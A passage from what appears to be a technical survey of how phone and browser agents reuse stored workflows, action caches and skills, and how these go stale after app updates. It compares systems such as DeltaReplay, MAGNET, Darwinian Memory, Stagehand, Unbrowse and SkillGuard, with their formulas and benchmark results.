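Five of the 100 steps taken from memory were harmful, meaning they pressed the wrong element, entered the wrong content or went in the wrong direction. All five had passed DeltaReplay's checks. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 2 to 11 percent. Replacing a value was the safest kind of adaptation, correct in 19 of 20 cases, while steps borrowed from other tasks were correct in 20 of 30.

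The base agent did more harm, but it also handled the harder steps, so the table doesn't prove that memory is safer. The labels also don't show how many harmful steps the agent noticed later.

DeltaReplay does not repeat a step from memory if the screen hasn't changed, so the agent doesn't get stuck repeating a tap that has no effect. It has no such rule for a harmful step that does change the screen. That mistake is caught only if the next screen doesn't match the record or the base agent notices it before declaring the task complete. PreAct has no such final check after a normal replay.

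### What carries over to an updated app

The mismatches in these experiments were mostly between tasks, such as a different name or amount, or a record that covered only part of the task. Bai, Chen and colleagues state that they did not vary the app version. The 9.1 percent for word-for-word replay is therefore little evidence of how a stale record would perform. Updates don't change the values in the request, so the adapt route, which replaces only those values, does not repair an old recording. After an update, DeltaReplay depends on the screen check and the base agent.

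Changes that the check can see should do little damage. If an update inserts a page or removes a button, the base agent performs that step, and replay resumes when a recorded screen appears again. Bai, Chen and colleagues put a limit on the loss. Suppose each step has a value between 0 and 1, the system accepts a correct match in a share p of steps with an average gain g, and it accepts a wrong match in a share δ. Its advantage over the base agent is then at least

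pg − δ

Discarded steps add nothing to either side, because the base agent acts as it would have without memory. An update that visibly breaks a step moves it from p to the discarded steps, so the agent loses only the gain from that step. An update that changes what a button does without changing how the screen looks moves the step into δ. The formula also counts a wrong step as at most one lost step, which understates the harm of a mistaken payment or message.

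DeltaReplay is poorly protected against this second kind of change. As long as the agent follows its record and the screen matches, no model checks whether the step still helps the task. The "Export" button that now publishes a report would pass the screen match, and so would the expense form with the new tax field, since one extra field hardly changes the overlap.

The good result with weakly related records may not carry over to old records of the same task either. DeltaReplay used the benchmark's task identifiers to recognize that the weakly related records came from other tasks. It borrowed only their navigation steps, and the prompt labeled the rest as belonging to a different task. For an old record of the same task, the prompt instead describes it as a successful run of exactly the current goal and doesn't mention the app's version.

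A developer could compare version numbers and treat every record from an older release as borrowed. The agent would then need a model call at each step and have to work out everything it types from scratch, losing much of the speed of replay. Adding a warning to the prompt would take less computation, but in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, telling agents about an update barely helped.

### A store that never changes

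Bai, Chen and colleagues froze the store before the tests. The alternative is to keep stored knowledge up to date. *UI-KOBE* (2026), for example, guides phone agents with a map of each app, which depends on the app's version and may need repair or new exploration after a major redesign. Freezing the store avoids that work and the risk of a bad repair.

Repeatedly rewriting memories can make a model much less accurate. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 rewrite its written lessons after each of 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without memory. Although the model had the correct solutions at every rewrite, its accuracy fell from 100 to 52.6 percent by the tenth round. When it summarised all the puzzles in one pass, accuracy stayed at 100 percent. Keeping the raw records worked about as well as the rewritten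 lessons in most of their comparisons.

These lessons were written in words, and the puzzles did not change over time. The result is a good reason to avoid constant rewriting by a model, but it is much weaker evidence about a single patch tested on the new release, such as those in REBASE.

The delays and errors from an unedited store also add up with use. If an update visibly breaks a step, the base agent must work it out again on every run, which takes about 20 seconds with Qwen3.8-Flash. If the step fails silently, DeltaReplay repeats the wrong action on every run. In Wu and colleagues' protocol, each device takes the wrong action at most once before the repair. For a monthly task on 100 phones, that is at most 100 wrong actions, compared with 1,200 in a year if nothing corrects the record.

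A developer could keep the old recording and add a new one beside it. Bai, Zhang and Feng do something similar by storing conflicting screens as separate branches of one template. DeltaReplay's screen check could then choose the recording that fits the installed release, if the two releases look different. If only a button's effect has changed, both recordings show the same screen before the press, so the agent would need the version number to choose between them.

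## Agent Workflow Memory, MAGNET and Darwinian Memory: written advice and the ageing of old entries

An agent that keeps an old workflow beside its replacement, with no version number to tell them apart, could choose between them by how often and how recently it has used each one. Two phone agents published in January 2026 use these measures. MAGNET ranks stored workflows by them, and Darwinian Memory deletes workflows that score poorly. Both rely on written descriptions, as Agent Workflow Memory (Wang et al., 2024) had already done for web agents.

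### How Agent Workflow Memory writes its workflows

Wang and colleagues give a language model the records of past tasks and ask it to write out the workflows they share. Each workflow has a short description of its purpose and a series of steps. Each step describes the page in words, then gives the next action and the reason for it. The model replaces specific details with placeholders, so a run that bought dry cat food produces a workflow for finding any named product. It also keeps the workflows short, because "search for a product" recurs in far more tasks than a complete purchase.

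If a developer has annotated examples, the model can write all the workflows in advance. Otherwise the agent learns as it works. After each task, a model judges whether the run succeeded, and a successful run yields new workflows w that go into the memory M for later tasks:

Mᵗ + {wᵗ} → Mᵗ⁺¹

In this way, an agent working on a map website first learned to find a place by its name and later extended that routine to look up the place's postcode. The rule only adds workflows, so an obsolete one stays in the prompt.

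The workflows helped on unchanged software. With them, an agent using GPT-4 completed 35.5 percent of the 812 tasks in WebArena, compared with 23.5 percent for the best earlier agent without site-specific human help. On Mind2Web, which scores each step against a recorded run, the share of correct steps rose from 36.2 to 45.1 percent.

Wang and colleagues did not test an updated application. Their closest test gave the agent workflows from entirely different kinds of website. The share of correct steps still rose from 18.6 to 32.6 percent, which suggests that a written routine can be useful on a page with a different layout. But the agent completed only 0.7 percent of those tasks, compared with 1.0 percent for an earlier agent without workflows, so the test is weak evidence that it could finish a job on redesigned software.

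The agent may also have followed its workflows too closely. It chose the right element on the page more often, but its score for choosing the right action on that element fell from 60.6 to 57.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the workflows sometimes suggested actions that didn't fit the page.

In another version, the agent could run a whole workflow as one command. Wang and colleagues describe how this fails when booking a flight, because typing "New York" opens a list of nearby airports and the command carries on without choosing one. An update that added such a list to a form would cause the same failure. An agent that reads the workflow as text looks at the page after each action, so it can pick an airport.

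Written workflows can get worse even when the application has not been updated. Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Workflow Memory on a simulated shop. The agent completed 64 percent of 50 new tasks with workflows drawn from 8 examples, but 20 percent with workflows drawn from 128, the same as without memory. Their experiments on rewriting memories showed a similar decline. They also found that summarising can remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. After an update, the missing condition could be the version of the application.

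### Several pictures for one function

*MAGNET* is based on the observation that an update often changes how an app looks or the order of its steps, but seldom what people use it for. For example, Twitter's icon became an X but still opens the same service. MAGNET's planner divides the request into subtasks and its actor carries them out. The planner and the actor each have their own memory.

Each entry in MAGNET's actor memory pairs a written description of a function, such as clicking the search icon to start a search, with pictures of the control. When the agent succeeds with a redesigned icon, MAGNET adds the new picture to the same entry, with its own date and record of use. The planner's memory stores each new written workflow as a separate entry, so it can hold several workflows for the same goal.

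The stored pictures help when the model doesn't recognise an icon. In one case, the agent had to share a link through Tumblr and opened Threads instead, but it chose the right app when it had the stored picture of Tumblr's icon. After an icon is redesigned, however, the memory has only the old picture until the agent finds the new icon unaided.

On the 61 easy tasks in AndroidWorld, MAGNET completed 26, while Agent-S, another agent with a memory, completed 25. In a separate test, the researchers filled MAGNET's workflow store with workflows from a different collection of phone tasks and ran the AndroidWorld tasks repeatedly. The agent completed 19 tasks with the original store and 25 after three rounds of learning. By then, 26 percent of the workflows it retrieved came from the original store.

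The agent turned to newer workflows, but similarity alone could explain this. MAGNET first selects the entries whose descriptions best match the request, and workflows from the AndroidWorld apps would match AndroidWorld tasks best. In an updated app, the old and new workflows may have the same description, and the choice between them would then depend on MAGNET's next step, which ranks the selected entries.

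### An old workflow against a new one

MAGNET gives each selected entry a retention score:

R = exp(−g / n)

Here n is the number of times the agent has retrieved the entry, and g is the number of retrievals of any kind since the agent last retrieved it. MAGNET ranks entries from the highest score to the lowest and uses their creation dates only to break ties.

Suppose the agent has retrieved its workflow for the monthly taxi claim 40 times when the portal adds a review page after "Submit". The agent retrieves the workflow once more, works out how to handle the extra page itself and files the claim. MAGNET then saves a second workflow that includes the review page. The old workflow now has n = 41 and the new one has n = 1, and both have g = 0. The table shows the ranking at the next claim.

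| Other retrievals before the next claim | Score of the old workflow | Score of the new workflow | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | New, because of its date |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.007 | Old |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.000000002 | Old |

The obsolete workflow ranks first unless the agent files two claims with nothing in between, and when it does, a planner that receives only the top workflow gets the wrong one. With 20 other retrievals between claims, the agent would have to repeat the claim 20 times in a row before the new workflow ranked above the old one.

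If the planner receives both workflows, both retrieval counts rise by one each time, so the old one keeps its lead. The planner sees their names and steps but not their dates, so it has to work out from the screen which route is current. The count also includes retrievals that led to failed tasks, so the old workflow would gain rank even if the agent failed every month by following it.

Ranking by date first would solve this example, but it would also favour any recent workflow, including one the agent had just learned on a phone still running the old release.

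### What Darwinian Memory replays

Mi and colleagues use words to find a stored procedure and then replay its exact actions. A planner describes each subtask by a precondition and a goal, such as "the expense form is open" and "attach the receipt". To find a match, the system compares both parts with each stored description and multiplies the two similarities:

score = sim(precondition) × sim(goal)

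A stored subtask with a similarity of 0.9 for both starting point and goal scores 0.81. One with nearly the same goal (0.95) but a different starting point (0.4) scores only 0.38. The starting point matters because the stored actions work only from the right screen. The table shows Mi and colleagues' results after removing parts of the system, using Qwen2.5-VL-72B on AndroidWorld.

| Version | Success rate |
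|---|---|
| Full system | 66.4% |
| No memory | 41.0% |
| No removal of old entries | 39.2% |
| Retrieval by goal alone | 29.7% |

The size of the loss from retrieval by goal alone is uncertain, because the success rates that Mi and colleagues give for easy, medium and hard tasks work out to about 34 percent overall for this version. For the version that removed nothing, they work out to about 43 percent, which would be slightly above the agent without memory. The figure for the agent without memory is also the best of several rounds, while the full system's is from its last round.

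The precondition gives little protection after an update. "The expense form is open" is still true when the form has a new field or one of its buttons does something different, so the system would find the old actions and replay them.

### How entries survive or disappear

Darwinian Memory gives each entry a survival value. With the settings that Mi and colleagues used, the formula is

S = [ln(1 + n) + v] × 1 / (1 + e^(0.5(Δt − T))) × 1 / (1 + K)

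The first factor grows with the number of uses n, and v adds 1 for a recent entry. The second factor falls towards zero once the time since the last use, Δt, exceeds T = 30 + 15 ln(1 + n) steps. The last factor lowers the value with each failed replay (K). After three failures, the system deletes the entry immediately.

The table applies the formula to four entries, assuming the agent performs ten subtasks each working day and each subtask counts as one step.

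| Entry | Survival value |
|---|---|
| Obsolete, used 40 times and again today, no recorded failure | 3.71 |
| New and correct, used once | 1.69 |
| Obsolete, used 40 times and again today, two recorded failures | 1.24 |
| Correct, used 40 times, but only once a month | Practically 0 |

When the store reaches its limit, the system sorts the entries by value and cuts the list where the values drop most sharply. It would probably delete the monthly workflow first, although the workflow is correct and the agent has used it for more than three years. For an entry with 40 uses, T is about 86 steps, or less than nine working days. The agent would then have to work out the claim again the next month, which would take time but do no other harm.

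An obsolete workflow that the agent uses every day stays in the store because the formula measures age from the last use. Its value falls only if the agent stops retrieving it or the system records a failure.

The system can easily miss a failure. A model judges the outcome from the list of actions and a final screenshot, and is instructed to assume success if the actions look right, unless the screenshot clearly contradicts them. If the goal was to press "Save", the model is supposed to treat a move to another screen as confirmation. A replay that presses "Submit" and ends on the new review page would therefore probably pass, and the system would record another success.

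Even if the check noticed every failure, the old actions could fail three times before the system deleted them, which could take three months for a monthly claim. Mi and colleagues chose three failures to protect correct entries from an unreliable check. A check that wrongly rejects one replay in ten would reject three in a row only once in a thousand. But their published algorithm never resets the failure count, so a correct workflow would reach three false failures after about 30 replays on average.

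The system also separately estimates how often each plan fails and suppresses risky ones. A good record from before the update protects an obsolete plan from suppression, because 40 successes followed by 3 failures give a raw failure rate of only 7 percent.

With a small probability, the agent ignores a stored procedure and solves the subtask from scratch. If the new run succeeds with fewer actions, it replaces the stored procedure. This rule would help after an update that shortened the route, but it would not replace a procedure that lacks a newly added review page, because the correct route is now longer.

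The experiments used the same app versions throughout, so they don't show how the system copes with an update. In one task, about which items were due on a given date, a memory entry misled an agent using Qwen3-VL-30B. The agent took every action from memory in the third round and failed. It succeeded in the next two rounds while still taking about 80 percent of its actions from memory.

### Removing entries by use or by usefulness

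*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* compared two ways to remove old records. One deletes records that the agent has seldom retrieved recently, and the other deletes those that have often led to poor results. The table shows the success rates of two agents, one that queries medical records and one that identifies attacks on a network. The strict judge compared each output with the correct answer, while the other judge was a language model.

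| Records removed | Medical agent, strict judge | Network agent, strict judge | Network agent, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 63.3% | 60.7% |
| Seldom retrieved | 39.0% | 61.8% | 59.6% |
| Poor results | 42.7% | 67.7% | 53.1% |

Removing seldom-used records made the medical agent's store 70 percent smaller and hardly changed either agent's success rate. Removing records based on their results helped both agents, but only when the judge was reliable. When a model judged the results, the network agent's success rate fell by more than seven percentage points. An agent that files expenses rarely has a correct answer to check its results against.

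Even with a reliable judge, the rule would be slow to reflect an update, because it averages a record's results over its whole history. A workflow that worked 40 times and then failed 10 times still has an 80 percent success rate.

Letting a model manage its own store doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent inspect, rewrite and delete its memories while it worked through 400 visual puzzles. With GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 78 percent without memory to 80 percent, then fell to 68 percent by the end. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 40 to 58 percent, then fell to 48. The agents damaged their own stores even though the puzzles, unlike software, didn't change.

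People seem unlikely to catch the errors. In interviews for *MemoSync* (2026), which proposes that developers and their agents manage memory together, no developer kept an agent's memory up to date. Ten usually looked at it only when a result was wrong, so they would have had no reason to look after a silent failure. Twelve couldn't see which memory the agent was following as it worked.

### Adapting the text or obeying it

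The main argument for written workflows is that a capable model can adapt them, as Ying and colleagues' agent did with its outdated manual. *MAGNET*'s results on unfamiliar tasks and apps also suggest that stronger models make better use of old workflows. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, each type of memory raised the share of correct steps by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. With Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the written workflows helped in some tests and slightly hurt in others. These gains are small, and none of the tests compared two releases of one app.

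The argument against written advice is that the model may follow it even when it doesn't fit what is on the screen. Choi and colleagues call this memory over-following. In their example, an agent working in LibreOffice retrieves a memory about the code editor VS Code and repeatedly opens VS Code. Their comparison of error rates covers four other kinds of error, so it doesn't show how common over-following is.

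This risk is probably greatest after an update. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* found that agents copy a stored record most closely when the new request resembles the old one, and an update can change the application while the request stays the same.

An outdated workflow may still mislead an agent when the store also holds the correct version. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests how much stored memories influence an agent's answers, found that an outdated memory could affect the answer even when the agent had recognised the newer one. Its cases concern personal preferences, so it offers only indirect evidence about procedures, but MAGNET's planner faces a similar conflict whenever it receives an old and a new workflow together.

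Direct evidence from updated software also supports caution about old workflows. In El Hattami and colleagues' GitLab experiment, the agent did worse with old written workflows from Agent Workflow Memory than when it started afresh, while the system that tested the page around each step lost no performance.

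## Recorded skills in Codex and Claude, and action caches in commercial browser agents

Written workflows also became a feature of ordinary office software in 2026. OpenAI announced Record & Replay for Codex on June 18 in its *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes, and Anthropic added a similar feature, Record a skill, to Claude in July. Both turn a demonstration into a skill that the model reads before it acts. Companies that sell browser agents to developers mostly store exact actions or code instead, and call a model again when the stored version no longer works.

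### From a demonstration to a skill

To record a workflow in Codex, the user picks "Record a skill" from a menu, approves the request to record and performs the task on a Mac. Codex captures the actions and window contents until the user stops recording, then drafts the skill. Users can read and edit the draft. OpenAI advises them to add preferences that a demonstration doesn't show, such as naming conventions and default values.

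To use a recorded skill in Codex, the user starts a new conversation, asks for the skill and supplies the values that differ this time, such as a file or a date range. Codex treats the skill as background for the task and does not replay the recorded clicks, despite the feature's name. It uses whatever tools it has, so it may click on the screen, act in a browser or use plugins that connect to a service directly. A skill recorded by clicking through a portal might therefore run without opening the portal.

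Claude's version runs in Cowork, a workspace in the Claude desktop app, also on a Mac. According to Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, Claude receives a video of up to about ten minutes showing the screen, along with the user's clicks, typing and voice. It then proposes a skill, which the user can read in full before saving or dismissing it. Anthropic keeps only a set of screenshots from the session, until the user deletes the task.

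The voice recording may help after an update because it can include the user's reasons, which a list of clicks would not contain. If the user says "I choose Travel because finance rejects taxis under Other", that reason still applies when the category menu has moved.

Claude stores the skill as a text file that starts with a name and a description of at most 200 characters. It uses the description to decide whether the skill fits a request, and reads the rest only when needed. An optional field lists the software packages that the skill requires and can specify a version, such as Python 3.8 or later. The format has no such field for the application whose screens the skill describes, though a user could choose to add the application's release to the description.

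### When the application changes

The main advice in OpenAI's Record & Replay guide is that the feature works best "when the steps are stable and the success criteria are clear". The guide doesn't cover what happens when a stable workflow later changes. It describes no check for a new version, no expiry date and no rule for updating the skill after Codex finds a different route.

Anthropic's guide doesn't cover changed applications either, but it describes a way to replace an old skill. If a new recording overlaps an existing skill, Claude proposes changes to that skill, and the user can accept them with one click. This avoids the problem in MAGNET's store, where the old workflow stays beside the new one and can outrank it. The user still has to notice that the skill is out of date, and the developers interviewed for *MemoSync* usually looked at an agent's memory only after a wrong result.

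Codex's skills also contain instructions for verifying the result, which could catch some silent failures. If the expense portal adds a review page after "Submit", an agent that looks for the claim under "Submitted" will find it missing.

The instruction to verify can itself become stale. If the portal renames the status "Submitted" to "Awaiting approval", an agent that files the claim correctly will find nothing under "Submitted" and may file it again. A safer instruction would have the agent look for a report with the same date and amount before filing again.

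Neither guide includes test results, so El Hattami and colleagues' GitLab experiment remains the closest measurement.

### Stagehand: a cache that compares the page

Stagehand is a browser automation tool from Browserbase. A developer writes a program made of short instructions, such as "click the Submit button". The first time an instruction runs, a model finds the element, and Stagehand saves its selector, which is the element's address in the page's structure.

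Browserbase's *We built caching into Stagehand. Here's how it works* explains how Stagehand decides whether it can reuse a saved selector. Stagehand combines the instruction, the web address, a snapshot of the page and the customer's project into a short code, then looks for a matching cache entry. If it finds one, it clicks without calling a model. If the page's text, images or structure have changed too much, the model finds the element again and Stagehand saves a new entry. Browserbase says the model also takes over if the page matches but the selector finds nothing.

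The match depends on the page itself, so the check also covers layouts that a company has turned on for only some customers, which comparing version numbers would miss.

The drawback is that harmless changes also force a model call. Browserbase advises developers to fix the browser window size and block advertising and analytics scripts, because small differences can alter the code. It recommends the cache for pages that look the same on every run and show no personal data. An expense portal that lists the employee's earlier claims would meet neither condition.

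When Browserbase introduced the cache, entries also expired after 48 hours. A job that files a claim once a month would never be able to reuse its entry, while one that fills in the same form thousands of times a day could reuse it constantly. Because of the expiry, a stale entry could cause damage for at most two days.

The comparison misses some updates, and Browserbase acknowledges that a page's meaning can change without an obvious change in its structure. Stagehand also caches each instruction separately, and the developer's program sets their order. After the portal adds its review page, the model may find "Submit" again, but the program has no instruction to press the second button.

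Browserbase also offers a cache for an agent's whole run, stored in local files. The software looks up a recording by the instruction, the starting URL and the agent's settings, but not by the page's content, so a redesigned site still matches the old recording. Browserbase tells developers to clear the files when the site changes or to turn on "self-healing", in which a model retries a failed action. Its sample code deletes files older than seven days, which helps even if nobody notices a change.

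### Skyvern and Browser Use: code that a model rewrites

Skyvern, another browser agent, generates code from a successful run. By default, if the code later fails, the agent takes over and Skyvern regenerates the code. Skyvern caches longer workflows in blocks, so if one block fails, the others can stay cached.

Skyvern's *Asking AI to build scrapers should be easy right?* reports that, across its customers, cached code cut the average run from about 279 to 120 seconds and from $0.11 to $0.04. For a monthly task, that saves 84 cents a year, and correcting a single mistaken expense claim could easily cost more.

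Browser Use has documented two approaches. In one, described in its guide *Deterministic rerun*, the agent solves a task once and saves a script that later runs execute without the agent. Simple checks look for an empty result or signs of an error in the output. If the output passes, a small model judges whether it looks right for the task. The guide lists the model cost of a successful cached run as zero, apparently not counting this judge.

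If the output fails either check, the full agent does the task again and saves a new script. Browser Use allows one such repair per run. If the new script also fails, Browser Use returns its output to the customer anyway.

Browser Use's newer guide describes an approach that starts a model on every run. The agent can still use the saved script, but the developer should ask it to check the live result and repair the script if the site has changed. This gives up part of the saving, but the model can detect problems.

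| Cache | What brings the model back | What happens to the stored version |
|---|---|---|
| Stagehand, single actions on the server | The page no longer matches, or the selector finds nothing | Stagehand saves a new entry for the changed page |
| Stagehand, whole runs in local files | A failed action, if the developer has turned on self-healing | Browserbase advises clearing the files after a redesign |
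| Skyvern, cached code | The code fails | Skyvern regenerates the code |
| Browser Use, script without an agent | The output is empty, shows an error or looks wrong to the judge | The agent saves a new script |
| Browser Use, script with an agent | The model runs every time | The agent repairs the script when the site has changed |

Repair can cause problems when the task changes something. For example, a cached script might submit the taxi claim but return an empty result because an update has moved the confirmation number. Browser Use's check detects the fault, but the agent then repeats the whole task and may file a second claim. PreAct's agent takes over from the current screen, so it may see that the claim has already gone through. Browser Use's own examples mostly read data from websites, where a repeated run does no harm.

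### Why errors are a poor trigger

Older sample code from Browserbase shows the weakness of a fallback that waits for an error. The program runs the cached action and calls the model only if the action raises an exception, the signal software gives when an operation fails. A click on the wrong button, or on the right button after its effect has changed, still succeeds as an operation. It raises no exception, so the program doesn't call the model.

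A worked example in Stagehand documentation hosted by Mintlify shows how Stagehand repairs a cached action after an update removes the internal name "submit" from a button. Stagehand searches for the old name, times out and calls a model, which finds the button. Stagehand then clicks it and saves the new selector. If the developers had instead kept the name but made the button open a review page, the old selector would still have worked and Stagehand would have kept the cached entry.

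Error-triggered repair also leaves the worst entries in the cache, the stale steps that fail without raising an error. Suppose an update makes ten cached steps stale and only four raise errors. After every workflow has run once, the model has replaced those four, but the other six are still in use. The fallback rate has dropped to zero, and the system looks healthy. Hyperbrowser, which sells a similar cache, includes a section on monitoring fallback rates in its guide, but those rates don't include failures that never trigger a fallback. In Wu and colleagues' Android tests, silent failures occurred in well over half of the runs with old recordings.

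A developer can add the missing check with a Skyvern command that asks a model a yes-or-no question about the current page. After pressing "Submit", the program could ask whether the page confirms that the claim has gone through, and alert the employee if it doesn't. This takes one model call per run, far fewer than a full agent would need. Skyvern lists a new form field among the events that cause a fallback, but an optional field, such as one for tax, would not stop the code or necessarily change the confirmation page.

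There is little public evidence of such failures in commercial products. In *Why Is Stagehand Caching the Wrong Actions or Repeating Old Ones*, a GitHub discussion, a user asks how to clear the cache or disable it for certain steps. The reply suggests turning caching off for critical actions or adding a version marker to the instruction, which would force a new cache entry. The discussion does not describe the site, the update or the consequences. There seems to be no public, dated incident report with usable detail. This is weak evidence of safety, because a customer who notices a wrong record may not trace it to a cached click.

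### Unbrowse: checking on a schedule

A system can also look for stale entries before anyone uses them. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes Unbrowse, which stores requests to a website's internal interfaces instead of clicks. When a page shows a price, for example, the browser has usually fetched it from an address that the visitor never sees. Unbrowse learns these addresses from an agent's browsing traffic and shares them with other agents, which can then request the data directly.

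On 94 websites, cached requests took 950 milliseconds on average, compared with 3,404 for browser automation that loaded the page. Learning a new interface took a mean of 12.4 seconds. On these averages, the number of uses needed to recover the extra time is

(12.4 − 3.4) / (3.4 − 0.95) ≈ 3.7

which fits the three to five uses that Tham and colleagues give for popular interfaces. An interface that changes sooner than that costs more time than it saves.

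Every six hours, a program on each agent's computer sends test requests to the stored interfaces. It compares the structure of each reply with the recorded structure, looking for changes such as a missing field or a number that has become text. If it finds a serious difference, it marks the interface for further checking. Unbrowse removes interfaces with confirmed failures from search results until they pass again, and ranks unreliable ones lower.

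If a site changes at a random moment, the next test comes three hours later on average. An agent that uses the interface once an hour would make about three requests in that time. The test runs only while the computer is on, so a laptop closed overnight would check less often.

Age lowers an interface's rank only slightly. Unbrowse calculates freshness from the number of days d since the last update:

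freshness = 1 / (1 + d/30)

The freshness value is 1 on the first day, 0.5 after 30 days and 0.25 after 90. Freshness accounts for 15 percent of the ranking score, similarity to the request for 40 percent and past reliability for 30 percent. A 30-day-old interface therefore loses 0.075 points out of 1, which a somewhat closer match in wording can offset.

Tham and colleagues also intended Unbrowse to demote an interface automatically after three failures in a row. The software counts the failures, but they had not yet connected the count to the demotion, so someone has to intervene. Before publishing an interface, Unbrowse also checks that its description is well formed, but doesn't send a live request.

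Scheduled tests are also limited to requests that only read data. A test request to the interface that files expense claims would file a claim, so Unbrowse doesn't test the interfaces where a stale entry could do the most harm. Comparing structures can't detect a change in a field's meaning if its name and type stay the same, and Xu and colleagues found this kind of change more harmful than a visible one.

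Tham and colleagues measured speed on information-retrieval tasks, using interfaces they had just cached. They did not measure how many outdated interfaces the six-hourly test found or missed.

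## SkillGuard and Repo2Skill-Evo: skills tied to a software release

Unbrowse has to send a request to find out whether a stored interface still works, but software can check many programming skills without running anything. These skills name the command to run, the package to install or the setting to change, and developers often publish what a new release does to each of these. Software can compare the skill's text with the published changes.

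*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, divides a skill's life into seven stages. The last is noticing that a skill no longer fits its surroundings, then revising or retiring it. Two 2026 projects study parts of this stage. SkillGuard looks for skills that a change has broken, and Repo2Skill-Evo tests whether agents can correct skills once they know what has changed.

### Contracts between a skill and its surroundings

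Existing monitoring tools watch values such as version numbers and web addresses, but they can't identify which of them a skill depends on. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) identify these dependencies first. They call each one a contract, meaning an assumption about the software that must stay true for the skill to work. Their system SkillGuard, published in May 2026, is meant to raise an alarm only when a change violates a contract.

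SkillGuard reads a skill in two passes. First, an ordinary text search collects 15 kinds of item, including web addresses, version numbers and command options. Then a language model labels each item as operational, if the skill needs it to work, or incidental, if it belongs to a comment, an example or a link to further reading. The model also adds assumptions that a text search would miss, such as the expected format of a server's reply. A skill typically yields 15 to 40 records of the form

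c = (t, r, v, e)

where t is the type of item, r its role (operational or incidental), v its value and e the passage it comes from. A known change also has a type, an old value, a new value and a source. SkillGuard reports a violation if the role is operational, the types are compatible, and the value in the skill matches the old value, allowing for differences in formatting.

For example, a skill for drawing a monthly sales chart with an imaginary program called chartkit might contain these lines:

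| Line in the skill | Type | Role |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana first wrote this guide on Python 3.11" | Version | Incidental |
| "Install chartkit 2.4" | Version | Operational |
| "Leave a margin of 2.4 cm" | Setting | Operational |

Suppose the company replaces Python 3.11 with a newer version and moves from chartkit 2.4 to 3.0. Its chart server also stops accepting files from older chartkit versions. The Python change matches only Ana's remark, so SkillGuard ignores it. The chartkit change matches the installation line, and SkillGuard reports that line along with the old and new version numbers. The margin contains the same digits but isn't a version, so it doesn't match.

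If the server still accepted files from chartkit 2.4, the old skill would keep working. SkillGuard's rule compares values and doesn't test the old version, so whoever lists the changes has to judge which ones break something.

### DriftBench and the cost of false alarms

Fan and colleagues built a benchmark, DriftBench, from 49 existing skills for software work. A language model proposed 422 changes that would make the skills stale, six to eight per skill. A second model and the researchers checked these proposals, leaving 174 pairs of a skill and a damaging change. The changes are of eight kinds: moved web addresses, new version numbers, changed settings, replaced programming interfaces, discontinued features, changed data formats, changed login methods and updated dependencies.

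Changes invented by a model may not resemble real ones, so the researchers added 107 changes from package registries and changelogs. They also included 599 cases that should not cause an alarm. In 49 of these nothing changed, in 300 only the formatting changed, and in 250 the change was to a value that does not affect the skill, such as a version number in a comment. Human reviewers inspected 176 of the 880 cases and corrected details in 14, but found none wrongly marked as stale or still valid.

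| Method | Stale cases found | False alarms on valid skills |
|---|---|---|
| Run the skill in a complete test environment | 100% | 0% |
| SkillGuard with Qwen3.6-Plus | 76% | 0% |
| Have a model extract the assumptions in a single pass | 45% | 0% |
| Search the text for old values | 30% | 0% |
| Check every address, version and setting, whatever its role | 30% | 40% |
| Scan package versions, like GitHub's update tool Dependabot | 11% | 10% |

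In a store of 100 skills, 10 of them stale, the method that checks every value would find three of the stale ones and raise false alarms about 36 valid ones. Only one alarm in 13 would be right, so the owner would probably soon stop reading them. SkillGuard would find seven or eight of the stale skills, usually with no false alarms. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6 percent.

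The 76 percent figure is less certain. Fan and colleagues' results by kind of change add up to only 42 cases, of which SkillGuard found 32. It found all eight moved addresses and new version numbers, but only three of five changed data formats and six of nine changed settings. When Fan and colleagues ran it with four other language models, it found between 24 and 62 percent.

The model's labels are also less reliable than the absence of false alarms suggests. When two people labelled 200 items by hand, about one in ten of the items SkillGuard had called operational turned out to be incidental. This mistake does no harm until a change matches the item. SkillGuard also made the opposite mistake, missing about one in six real dependencies.

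### Repairing a skill from the violated contract

When SkillGuard finds a violation, it gives a model the skill, the failed record, and the old and new values when available. The model writes two corrected versions, and SkillGuard keeps the first one that passes a check.

| What the model received | Repairs that passed | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the statement that the skill was stale | 2 of 20 | 1 |
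| A plain description of the change | 12 of 20 | 1 |
| A request to criticise and revise its own work | 16 of 20 | 3 |
| The violated contract | 25 of 32 | 1 |

The model needs information about what changed, but the contract format matters less. The gap between the contract and the plain description could easily be due to chance, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. The contract used fewer tokens, about 10,000 per skill compared with 18,000 for the three rounds of self-criticism.

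SkillGuard found and repaired 25 of the 42 stale cases (60 percent) and missed ten. It repaired none of the three cases in which a login method changed, which usually require new steps rather than a new value.

The check passes a skill if all the new values are in the text and the old ones are gone. In the chartkit example, a skill that said "Install chartkit 3.0" would pass even if its next line used a command that version 3.0 had removed.

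### What a stale line costs

Neither project measured how much worse agents perform with stale skills. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) measured this for instruction files, which resemble skills except that coding agents read them at the start of every session. The study used three real lines that had gone stale: a test command, the location of a piece of code and a procedure for adding a component. Two Claude models then fixed 22 bugs with the line left stale, corrected or deleted, in 732 runs.

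The agents fixed nearly every bug in all three conditions. They followed the stale test command in 78 of 80 runs and the stale procedure in 55 of 80, but never went to the stale code location, because none of the tasks required it. The test command named a folder that the developers had moved, so it ran no tests. The agents piped its output through a second command to shorten it, and because the second command finished normally, the system recorded the failed call as a success. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the stale command, the model's first check of its repair ran no tests.

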